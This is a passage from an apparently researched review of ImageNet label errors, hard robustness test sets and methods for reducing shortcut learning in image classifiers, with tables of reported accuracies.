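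The differences are larger when models see only part of a picture. Volkov and colleagues made a tight crop from each of the 96,051 boxes in ReImageNet. These crops cover a third of the original picture on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops by enlarging each box as far as possible without touching another box. The expanded crops cover 82% of the picture on average and each contain exactly one labelled object.

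| Model | Whole pictures | Tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (supervised) | 90.5% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL (supervised) | 88.3% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| DINOv3 with ImageNet neighbours | 87.8% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| SigLIP 2 giant (image-text) | 89.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

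EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on tight crops and Gemma 4 loses 15.7, which puts Gemma 4 slightly ahead. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33% when the scene is removed and that multimodal language models are much more robust. However, Gemma 4 is the only multimodal language model in this comparison.

Part of this loss comes from a harder task rather than the missing scene. On a whole picture, a model can choose the easiest object because any valid label counts as correct, but on a crop it has to name one particular object, such as a sock in the corner. Expanded crops keep most of the scene, yet EVA-02 still loses 13.6 points on them and Gemma 4 loses 9.6. These losses are similar as a share of each model's accuracy on whole pictures, at 15% and 13%.

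The difference between expanded and tight crops is a better guide to the effect of losing the surroundings. It is about 20 points for EVA-02, 13 for EfficientNetV2-XL, 7 for SigLIP 2 giant and 6 for Gemma 4. The comparison is still imperfect, because the team made no expanded crops for boxes that overlapped others, and tight crops of small objects are blurry when enlarged. But the gap between EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 giant is large, even though both models recognise objects well in whole pictures. Training on ImageNet's typical views probably explains some of this gap, as Volkov and colleagues suggest.

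### What carries over from ImageNet

Despite these losses, models that score better on ImageNet usually score better on other image sets too. Barbu and colleagues found this with ObjectNet in 2019, and it also held for ImageNet-V2. Even for Dollar Street, *STAMP* reports a rank correlation of 0.90 with ImageNet accuracy, where 1 would mean that the models rank in exactly the same order.

Ranking models by ImageNet accuracy is less reliable when they were trained on different data. In Bolya and colleagues' tests, an image-text model called DFN scores 84.3% on ImageNet and 79.6% on the classes ObjectNet shares with it. The middle-sized version of their own model scores 83.5% and 84.7%. DFN is 0.8 points ahead on ImageNet but 5.1 points behind on ObjectNet, so someone choosing between them for household objects by ImageNet accuracy alone would have picked the less accurate model.

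Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether progress in model design also carries over. Their dataset, *ImageNot*, is about as large as ImageNet but deliberately different otherwise. It has different classes, and its pictures were chosen using noisy web captions. They trained well-known network designs from scratch on each dataset. The designs ranked in the same order on both, and each new design improved on earlier ones by a similar amount.

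ObjectNet tests a network already trained on ImageNet, including whatever cues it picked up there. But for *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt trained each network again from scratch, which removed any cues specific to ImageNet. A design can therefore be better in general even if every network trained on ImageNet also learns that dataset's biases.

*ImageNot* also has collection biases, since its pictures came from the web with imperfect labels. A design that is unusually good at learning such biases could score higher than others on both datasets. To rule this out, someone would have to train the same designs on pictures gathered under controls like ObjectNet's and compare the results, but ObjectNet has only about 160 pictures per class and its licence forbids training on them.

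## Do hard test sets measure robustness or wrong labels?

The best models now match about nine in ten of ImageNet's labels, so most of its pictures no longer help to compare them. Researchers have made harder tests by gathering pictures in new ways, and also by using a failure screen, which runs models on a large collection and keeps only the pictures that the models get wrong. They hope to collect pictures that are hard for a good reason, such as an unusual view or the lack of a cue that models use as a shortcut. But a model that recognises the object is also marked wrong if the label is wrong, so the screen keeps mislabelled pictures too.

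### Three tests built from failures

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A to see how models do when simple shortcuts fail. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with each other, then downloaded pictures that users had labelled on websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, which collects wildlife photographs. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers deleted a picture if either network got any crop right or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also kept at most 15 pictures for each kind of mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx.

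Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes chose clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the screen, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes, and the students kept 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures. The team estimated that the students could label about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, a standard network of the time, got about 2% right.

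In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that some failures on hard test sets come from how a picture frames the object. Enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and cropping them to the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. For their own test, they took pictures from ImageNet and six related test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They made 324 crops of each picture, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and kept only the pictures that a CLIP model got wrong in every crop.

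This screen left 13,925 pictures, many of them with doubtful labels. One author flagged 3,133 pictures, and students then accepted or rejected the labels. After this check and two smaller clean-ups, 10,980 pictures remained. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong. The best model they tested, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39%.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used pictures generated by Stable Diffusion instead of photographs. The prompts combined 113 classes with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, as in "A backpack in the wheat field". The object in the prompt became the label, so the label was set in advance, as it was by ImageNet's search queries. A CLIP model got about 94% of the generated pictures right. The team kept only those that four models all got wrong, and 4,835 remained after students and Mechanical Turk workers checked them.

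ResNet-101 scores 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. LLaVA, an early multimodal language model, scores 49.7% on ImageNet-D, but this is no better than guessing, because it only had to choose between the label and the wrong class that CLIP ranked most likely.

### What gets through a screen

Guo ran such screens on ImageNet's validation set to measure how many wrong labels they collect, and used ReImageNet to decide which labels were wrong. The study used 103 classifiers, with 66 supervised models as the main group. The table includes reruns of the rules behind ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard, without the human checks that followed.

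| Pictures kept | Share of all pictures | Share of these with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| ImageNet-D's four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 supervised models fail | 3.8% | 61% |
| ImageNet-Hard's CLIP model fails on all 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% |

All 66 supervised models get the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Of these pictures, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model can fail by naming a different one. The builder of a hard test wants correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model names a class that is present, and only 11% are of this kind.

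The ImageNet-Hard rule keeps fewer pictures than the 66 models do, but a smaller share of the pictures it keeps are mislabelled. Zooming gives a model more chances to match a wrong label, presumably when a crop frames a similar object. Of the mislabelled pictures that ResNet-50 first got "wrong", 78% had at least one crop for which it gave the original label.

### Why wrong labels pile up

The share of wrong labels among the survivors follows from three other shares. Let π be the share of all pictures with a wrong label, c the share of those wrongly labelled pictures that survive the screen, and f the share of all pictures that survive. Out of N pictures, πN have a wrong label and cπN of these survive. The total number of survivors is fN. The share of survivors with a wrong label, θ, is therefore

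θ = cπN / fN = π × c / f

ReImageNet gives a clear verdict on 48,912 labels and rejects 5,410 of them, so π is 11.1%. Of these 48,912 pictures, 1,833 survive when all 66 models must fail, so f is 3.75%. Since 61% of the survivors are mislabelled, about 1,118 of the 5,410 wrongly labelled pictures survive, which makes c about 21%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 ≈ 0.61

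The other 715 survivors come from 43,502 correctly labelled pictures, of which 1.6% survive. Wrongly labelled pictures are about 13 times as likely to survive.

Nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled pictures are left out of the hard set because at least one of the 66 models gives the same wrong label as ImageNet.

Better models make this problem worse. They get more of the correctly labelled pictures right, so f falls faster than c. Wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's apparent mistakes and 42% of the most accurate supervised model's. On CIFAR-10, where people disagree with only 0.8% of the labels, one of the strictest screens kept 13 pictures, seven of them mislabelled.

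The same arithmetic applies to generated pictures. Suppose an image generator fails to draw the requested object in 1 of every 100 pictures. If 90% of these failures pass a filter that keeps 3% of all pictures, then 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.03, or 30%, of the pictures kept do not show the object. A collection with few errors can therefore produce a poor test set unless people carefully check the pictures that pass the filter.

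### Are the rejected labels really wrong?

Guo's result depends on annotators being right about pictures that were difficult for every model. Kisel and colleagues had found that trained annotators often changed their minds about such pictures when they saw other suggestions. But if an annotator replaces one wrong dog breed with another, the original label is still an error. The share of wrong labels among the surviving pictures is even higher, at 69%, according to ReaL, which used different raters.

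Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) came to a different conclusion in an earlier study, *Trivial or impossible*. They compared 11 very different models and found that nearly all of them misclassified the same 11.5% of the validation pictures. They judged label errors to be only a minor cause, but they identified those errors with an algorithm instead of relabelling the pictures. The ImageNet-D rule keeps a similar share of the validation set, and 41% of those pictures have a wrong label. Most of the "impossible" pictures may therefore have correct labels, but 41% is too large a share to call minor.

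Some of the difficulty is real. When Meding and colleagues showed people one picture that the models classified easily and one they got wrong, people could tell which was which 81% of the time. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine 676 apparent mistakes by a strong model. The reviewers judged 298 to be correct, unclear or due to a faulty label, and classed 41% of the remaining 378 as major mistakes, which a person who understood the classes would find obviously wrong.

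### What people removed before release

The replays do not give the error rates of the released tests, because the tests' builders also used other pictures and hand-checked the ones that remained. About half of ImageNet-Hard's pictures come from ImageNet, so Guo could match most of these to their originals and use ReImageNet's labels. For 32% of the 5,464 matched pictures with a clear verdict, none of the answers that the test accepts is correct.

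For the other sources, a volunteer judged 200 pictures without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and rejected 41% of those pictures' labels. Weighting each part of the test by its size gives an overall error rate of about 36%, or 44% after correcting for errors that the volunteer missed in a control sample. Both figures are more than twice Taesiri and colleagues' estimate.

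The clean-up probably removed many errors. ImageNet-Hard accepted ReaL's labels as well as the original ones, and in a replay with the same rule, 56.5% of labels were wrong before any checking. But the students saw only the pictures one author had flagged, and they had to accept or reject a given label, much as workers did in the CONTAINS task.

ImageNet-A did much better. The volunteer rejected 10% of the 140 labels they could judge, compared with 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole and 6.5% for ImageNet's pictures of the same 200 classes. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%, and the volunteer found another 60 pictures unclear. If all 60 were mislabelled, the error rate would be 37%. Still, there is no clear sign that ImageNet-A has more wrong labels than ImageNet.

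The graduate students' selection is the most likely reason. They kept only one in 18 of the dragonfly pictures on their shortlist, so they could discard anything doubtful. When Guo repeated the automatic part of the screening on ImageNet's pictures, 24% of the pictures that passed had a wrong label.

Even that 24% is low for a screen that keeps only 2.3% of the pictures, because the model can choose among only 200 classes. It can't wrongly choose one of the other 800, so it matches many more labels, whether they are right or wrong. In the formula, c and f fall by a similar factor, so θ barely changes. With all 1,000 classes available, the same rule keeps 6.9% of the pictures, and 28% of those have a wrong label.

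### A lower bound from two models that agree

Few derived test sets have been fully relabelled, so Volkov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant to estimate the minimum number of wrong labels in six of these sets. The two models tend to make different mistakes, so an answer they agree on is usually right. The six include ImageNet-R, which contains art and other depictions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches.

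The method has three steps. The team first found the ImageNet pictures on which both models agreed and used ReImageNet to measure how often their shared answer was wrong. It then found the pictures in the derived set on which they agreed and measured how often their answer differed from that set's label. If the models are wrong together equally often on both sets, wrong labels must explain the excess:

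minimum number of wrong labels = (disagreement with the set's labels − shared error on ImageNet) × number of pictures on which the models agree

For ImageNet-V2, this is (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Test set | Pictures on which the models agree | Shared error on ImageNet | Disagreement with the set's labels | Minimum number of wrong labels | Share of the whole set |
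|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

These numbers are lower bounds only if the assumption about shared errors holds. ImageNet-A's pictures were selected because two networks misclassified them, so GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant may also share wrong answers on them more often than on ordinary pictures. If the two models shared a wrong answer on 8% of the agreed pictures instead of 2.57%, the minimum for ImageNet-A would fall from 433 to 241. Also, ReImageNet accepts several labels for a picture, while the derived sets usually have one, so some of the excess may come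 from correct answers that name another object.

The bounds could also be far too low, because the method misses wrong labels on pictures where the two models disagree, and wrong labels that both models also predict. An independent human relabelling of ImageNet-V2, which Guo used, found that 11.9% of its labels were wrong, well above the method's minimum of 4.4%.

The estimates support the claim that derived sets contain label errors, but not that they contain a higher rate of them than ImageNet does. Volkov and colleagues conclude that these sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors, because the disagreement rates are 1.7 to 5.8 times the shared error on ImageNet. But that shared error is how often the two models are wrong, so it doesn't measure ImageNet's label errors. ImageNet's label error rate is about 12%, higher than any of the six lower bounds.

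### How much of the fragility remains

Correcting the labels changes how to interpret a low score more than it changes the ranking. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, about half of the best model's apparent errors are on pictures whose accepted answers are all wrong. When Guo added ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers, the model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But under this scoring, a model still gets credit for matching an original label, even a wrong one.

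A stricter comparison counts a prediction as correct only if it matches a class that ReImageNet's annotators found, and leaves out pictures with no ImageNet-1k class. The best model's accuracy then rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance. Of its former errors, 26% now count as correct, but 13% of its former successes now count as errors because they matched a label that the annotators rejected. No model in the top ten moves more than two places in the ranking.

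The choice of models used to select pictures can also distort a comparison. ImageNet-Hard kept pictures that a CLIP model had misclassified, and that model scored 1.86% on them. Image-text models have an average effective robustness of −3.7 points on ImageNet-Hard, which rises to +2.1 with corrected answers. However, two multimodal language models supplied the corrections outside the ImageNet half, partly from classes that an image-text model had proposed. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the average rises only from −12.5 to −8.4. Correcting labels cannot remove the disadvantage of being tested on pictures chosen because a similar model failed on them.

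Guo also tested whether hard pictures stay hard once people have confirmed their labels. For each of 5,735 validation pictures, at least 50 of the 66 supervised models gave a wrong answer, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on these pictures. According to both ReImageNet and ReaL, 444 of them show only the labelled class. The 36 models averaged 44% on those 444, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

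## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

Correcting a test set's labels gives a fairer measure of a model but doesn't change what the model learned. To change that, researchers need different training pictures, different labels or a different training method.

### Choosing pictures by their captions, or taking new ones

Shirali and Hardt advise anyone who wants a varied dataset to choose candidates by a short description, such as a caption, instead of looking at the pictures. LAIONet, which they built this way, is more varied than ImageNet, but only about 4% of the pictures whose captions named a class passed the later filters, and 85 of the 1,000 classes ended up with none. The other 915 classes have about 900 pictures each on average, with far more for common things than for rare ones. A version with at most 50 pictures per class has about 39,000 pictures instead of the possible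 45,750, because some classes have fewer than 50.

A stricter match between caption and class makes the labels cleaner but leaves fewer classes. Shirali and Hardt did not intend LAIONet as a training set, so it doesn't show whether models trained on such pictures would depend less on typical views.

A lenient human check might keep most of the variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caption search for teapots returns 45% typical teapots, 45% unusual ones and 10% other things. A strict check accepts 90% of the typical teapots, 30% of the unusual ones and 5% of the other things. A lenient check, which rejects only obvious mistakes, accepts 98%, 85% and 20%.

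| | No check | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the pictures kept | 10% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Unusual teapots among the teapots kept | 50% | 46% | 25% |

In this example, the lenient check removes most of the errors but little of the variety. It would work less well for classes with many lookalikes, such as terriers.

Commissioning new photographs gives more control, because the organisers choose the view and the photographer knows what the object is. But ObjectNet's 5,982 workers supplied only about eight usable pictures each. At that rate, a training set as large as ImageNet-1k's would need about 153,000 workers, and few of them could photograph a koala or a fireboat. The method therefore suits test sets of household objects better than general training sets.

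### Better questions and better-prepared annotators

Showing people the alternative labels together corrects many labelling mistakes. Beyer and colleagues tested this by showing raters model predictions that counted as mistakes under either the original labels or ReaL, alongside the supposedly correct labels and sample pictures of those classes. The raters decided whether each prediction was really a mistake. By their judgements, ReaL had removed more than half of the original labelling mistakes.

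The work was feasible because models had shortened the list of labels. Five raters completed each of 37,988 tasks, each with up to eight labels, so they gave at most about 1.5 million answers. Asking five raters about all 1,000 classes for every validation picture would have required 250 million answers.

Adding crowd workers is a poor substitute for expert knowledge when classes are closely related. Volkov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels. They recommend building on sources that specialists already check, such as the wildlife sites iNaturalist and eBird.

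For ReImageNet, annotators studied approved examples and practised on classes chosen for their difficulty until their work met a set standard. Even so, the guidelines needed repeated changes, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can annotate a dataset of this size properly in one pass.

In ReImageNet's second pass, suggestions from multimodal language models appear as dashed boxes that annotators can accept or ignore. Volkov and colleagues say that combining people and models this way gives the best quality now achievable at scale. Their main evidence is the earlier experiment in which annotators often adopted GPT-4o's answers. The experiment makes their claim plausible, but it isn't an independent test because the same annotators judged the result.

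### When models propose the labels

Model suggestions can pull labels towards the models' own errors, either by persuading an annotator or by leaving out the right answer.

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of missing answers in MS-COCO Caption, a test of matching photographs to captions. The test counts each caption as correct for only one photograph, although a caption about a man playing tennis fits many. To find the missing matches, five image-text models each proposed their top five matches for about 1,300 captions and a similar number of photographs. Mechanical Turk workers judged 43,200 pairs and accepted about half.

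The team then made five smaller versions of the new test, each using only one model's proposals, and scored all five models on every version. A model's first choice of photograph for a caption earned one point if workers had accepted it completely and half a point if only partially. The table shows the average scores in per cent, with one row for each source of proposals and one column for each model tested.

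| Source of proposals | PVSE's score | VSRN's score | PCME's score | ViLT's score | CLIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVSE only | 76.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| VSRN only | 63.6 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| PCME only | 67.6 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| ViLT only | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| CLIP only | 42.0 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| All five models | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

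Every model came first, or joint first, on the version of the test built from its own proposals. When the test included all the models' proposals, ViLT came fourth and CLIP last. The human judgements were the same throughout, so the rankings changed only because the versions contained different pairs. Leaving the proposing model out of the comparison wouldn't solve this, because on CLIP's version ViLT beats three models that outscore it on the full test.

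Chun and colleagues found that the scores came closer to those on the full test as they combined proposals from more models. Some of this was inevitable, because they used the full test as their standard and it contained all the proposals. Still, using several dissimilar models is a sensible precaution.

The problem is probably smaller for ImageNet, where a picture has 1,000 possible labels instead of thousands of possible captions. ReaL's six models proposed at least 97% of the labels chosen by experts, but the experts had chosen from the proposals of 19 models, so the figure doesn't account for labels that all 19 missed. ReImageNet's annotators can pick any class, so they can add a label that wasn't suggested, but a wrong suggestion could still sway them.

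### Two changes to training

The training set is 26 times as large as the validation set, so relabelling it by hand is expensive. Chun and colleagues' cheaper round cost $0.78 per 20 judgements, or about 4 cents each. At that price, five judgements on each of seven candidate labels for every training picture would cost about $1.7 million. Skipping the pictures on which models agree might halve the cost. Volkov and colleagues based ReImageNet's definitions on the validation pictures, so the definitions might not fit the training pictures, which differ in classes such as "canoe".

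Beyer and colleagues tried two changes that need no new human labels. The first concerns how a model turns its scores into probabilities. An ImageNet classifier gives each class k a score zₖ and normally computes

probability of class k = e^(zₖ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j)

These probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't be 90% sure of both "monitor" and "desk". Beyer and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no question for each class instead:

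probability of class k = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₖ))

Now both probabilities can be high, but each training picture still has only one label. If a picture shows a desk and a monitor but is labelled "monitor", training treats "no" as the correct answer for "desk". Suppose 60% of pictures showing both are labelled "monitor" and 40% "desk", and nothing in the pictures separates the two groups. Under either formula, the model's loss is lowest when it gives "monitor" 60% and "desk" 40%, so its first guess is always "monitor". Separate questions therefore can't remove label bias unless the labels change too.

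The second change was to filter the training set. Beyer and colleagues split it into ten parts, trained the classifier BiT-L on nine of them and used it to predict the labels of the tenth. They repeated this for each part and deleted every picture whose label differed from BiT-L's prediction, about 10% in all. The filter removes many random errors, but it can strengthen a bias. In the desk example, BiT-L would predict "monitor" for every picture, so the filter would delete the 40% labelled "desk". It also deletes correctly labelled pictures that BiT-L misclassifies.

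The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after 90 and 900 passes through the training set.

| Training method | Original labels, 90 passes | ReaL, 90 passes | Original labels, 900 passes | ReaL, 900 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 82.5% | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 76.3% | 83.0% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| Filtered training set | 76.4% | 82.8% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Both changes | 76.6% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 84.1% |

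Both changes help, especially in long training. With standard training, extending from 270 to 900 passes through the data lowers ReaL accuracy by 1.3 points, probably because the model memorises wrong labels. With both changes, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

There is little sign that the two changes reduce label bias in particular. A method that did so should raise ReaL accuracy more than original accuracy, but after 900 passes through the training data they raise ReaL accuracy by 2.5 points and original accuracy by 2.6. Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues compared, a gain of 2.6 points on the original labels went with a gain of about 2.2 on ReaL. The ReaL gain from the two changes is only 0.3 points larger, which could be chance.

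Models usually train on random crops of ImageNet pictures, and a crop may leave out the object that the label names. To address this, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, ran a strong classifier over each training picture and gave each crop the classifier's predicted labels for that region. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.9% accuracy on the original labels. But nobody checked the new labels by hand, so a model trained on them can inherit the classifier's biases.

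### Suppressing a known shortcut

Researchers can alter the training pictures so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, but only if they have noticed the shortcut and know how to edit it. Repainting ImageNet in random styles stopped texture from predicting the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures relied much more on shape.

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, correct a model after training, with help from a multimodal language model. They first calculate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer and group the influential pixels into regions. GPT-4o then receives the picture, the regions and an expert's short description of the class, and judges which regions are irrelevant. Finally, the team trains the classifier further with

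loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of squared gradients over the irrelevant pixels)

A pixel's gradient measures how strongly a small change to that pixel affects the output, so the penalty term discourages the model from using irrelevant regions. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy rose with λ up to a point and then collapsed, because the penalty outweighed the loss for classifying digits.

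One of their medical tests used knee X-rays. Half of the healthy knees in the training set had a hospital tag at the edge, compared with 2.5% of the arthritic knees, so the classifier learned to treat a tag as a sign of health. The correction raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by about 16 points without lowering overall accuracy. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, the gain was about 20 points. Discarding pictures until the groups were balanced helped the worst group even more but reduced overall accuracy considerably. The correction also helped in a second test, on skin photographs where the classifier had learned to use coloured bandages as a shortcut.

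The main human work is writing the class descriptions, which Koebler and colleagues admit can be difficult when experts recognise something by intuition. ImageNet-1k would need 1,000 of them. The method also works best when the shortcut and the object occupy different parts of the picture, so it might help with a feeder beside a hummingbird, but probably less with a watermark across a carton, and hardly at all with JPEG traces, which cover the whole picture.

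### Guidance from a language model

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, add information about how classes relate to each other, which a single label doesn't contain. Their explicit method represents a description of each class with a language model. It then trains the vision model so that pictures of classes with similar descriptions get similar representations:

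loss = usual loss + λ × (average squared difference between picture similarity and description similarity)

The average is over all pairs of pictures in a batch. The implicit method passes each picture's features through a block taken from a language model, whose weights stay fixed, before the features reach the classifier. It does this without an extra term.

The table includes two tests with planted shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the training set shows water birds on water and land birds on land, and the test set also includes the opposite combinations. In Skewed-CelebA, nearly all the women in the training set are blonde and nearly all the men are not, so hair colour predicts gender.

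| Test | Standard | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| Water birds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The implicit method does better on the two shortcut tests but loses accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR pictures. Some of the difference may come from its training algorithm, which Gowda and colleagues changed because of the language block.

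The 94% gain reported for the implicit method on women who are not blonde is relative to a very low starting point. With two possible answers, 53.8% is barely better than chance. The score of 20.2% for water birds on land is far worse, so the model still labels most of these birds by their background.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Gowda et al. and Koebler et al. planted or studied one main shortcut per dataset. Li et al., who discovered the carton watermark, found that several methods for reducing one shortcut made models depend more on another. In one of their tests, models could use either the background or a nearby object to predict the type of car.

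The way models learn suggests why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the background and the nearby object each match the label in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. A model that has learned only the background gives the correct label an average probability of

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

This leaves an average error of 9.5 percentage points to drive further learning. If researchers make the background useless, the average error returns to 50 points, and the push towards using the nearby object becomes about five times as strong. The push towards learning the car's shape also grows, but the nearby object may be easier to learn.

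Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate final layer against each shortcut and combines the results. It avoids the trade-off for the shortcuts it covers, but someone has to identify them first. Testing a model on several known shortcuts at once would at least show whether a remedy has reduced the model's reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another.

### Accepting any valid label

Scoring models differently takes far fewer resources than retraining them. ReaL and ReImageNet accept any valid label, and Volkov and colleagues also accept near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook".

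The objection is that this makes the test easier. If a model recognises any given object 70% of the time, independently, it has a 97% chance of recognising at least one out of three. It can score well by naming the easiest object and ignoring the rest. The scoring rule matters a great deal on ReImageNet's 16,666 multi-label pictures:

| Labels that count as correct | EVA-02 | SigLIP 2 giant | GPT-5.4 |
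|---|---|---|---|
| The largest object's | 58.8% | 57.5% | 51.2% |
| Either of the two largest objects' | 84.7% | 82.0% | 72.1% |
| Any object's | 91.1% | 87.7% | 77.2% |

Requiring the label to name the largest object isn't a good solution, because people may care more about a smaller one. For example, a tiny hockey puck can be the first thing a viewer notices.

Accepting any of a picture's labels is permissive, but in practice the extra labels seem only to roughly offset the difficulty of a crowded picture. Among pictures whose original label the annotators confirmed, EVA-02 scores 96.9% when there is one label and 96.7% when there are several. GPT-5.4 scores 80.9% and 80.6%.

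Beyer and colleagues suggest a stricter measure for models that approach a perfect score, in which the second and third predictions must also be valid. These predictions were much less accurate than the first, and they tended to be more accurate in models whose first predictions were more accurate.

Another strict option is to test models on crops that contain one labelled object, so that only one answer is right. Volkov and colleagues' expanded crops do this and keep much of the scene, but they cover only about 40% of the labelled boxes. Leaving out overlapping boxes removes many of the crowded scenes where the original labels were most arbitrary.

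### Why the 2012 labels are still in use

ReaL has been available since 2020, yet most papers still report accuracy on the original labels. The main reason is probably that researchers want to compare new models with a decade of published scores, which aren't comparable with scores computed with several accepted labels per image. The relabelling projects also produced conflicting labels, so there has been no obvious replacement. ReImageNet is recent, and its second round of checking isn't finished.

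Researchers also have little to gain by switching to corrected validation labels. Classifiers are still trained on the old labels, so they fit the old validation labels best. Correcting the validation labels hardly raises the strongest supervised models' scores or changes their ranking. The benefit is larger in comparisons with image-text models and multimodal language models.

Reporting both scores keeps new results comparable with older ones and shows how much a model's accuracy depends on the choice of labels. It takes almost no extra work, because researchers can score the same predictions against both sets of labels without running the model again.
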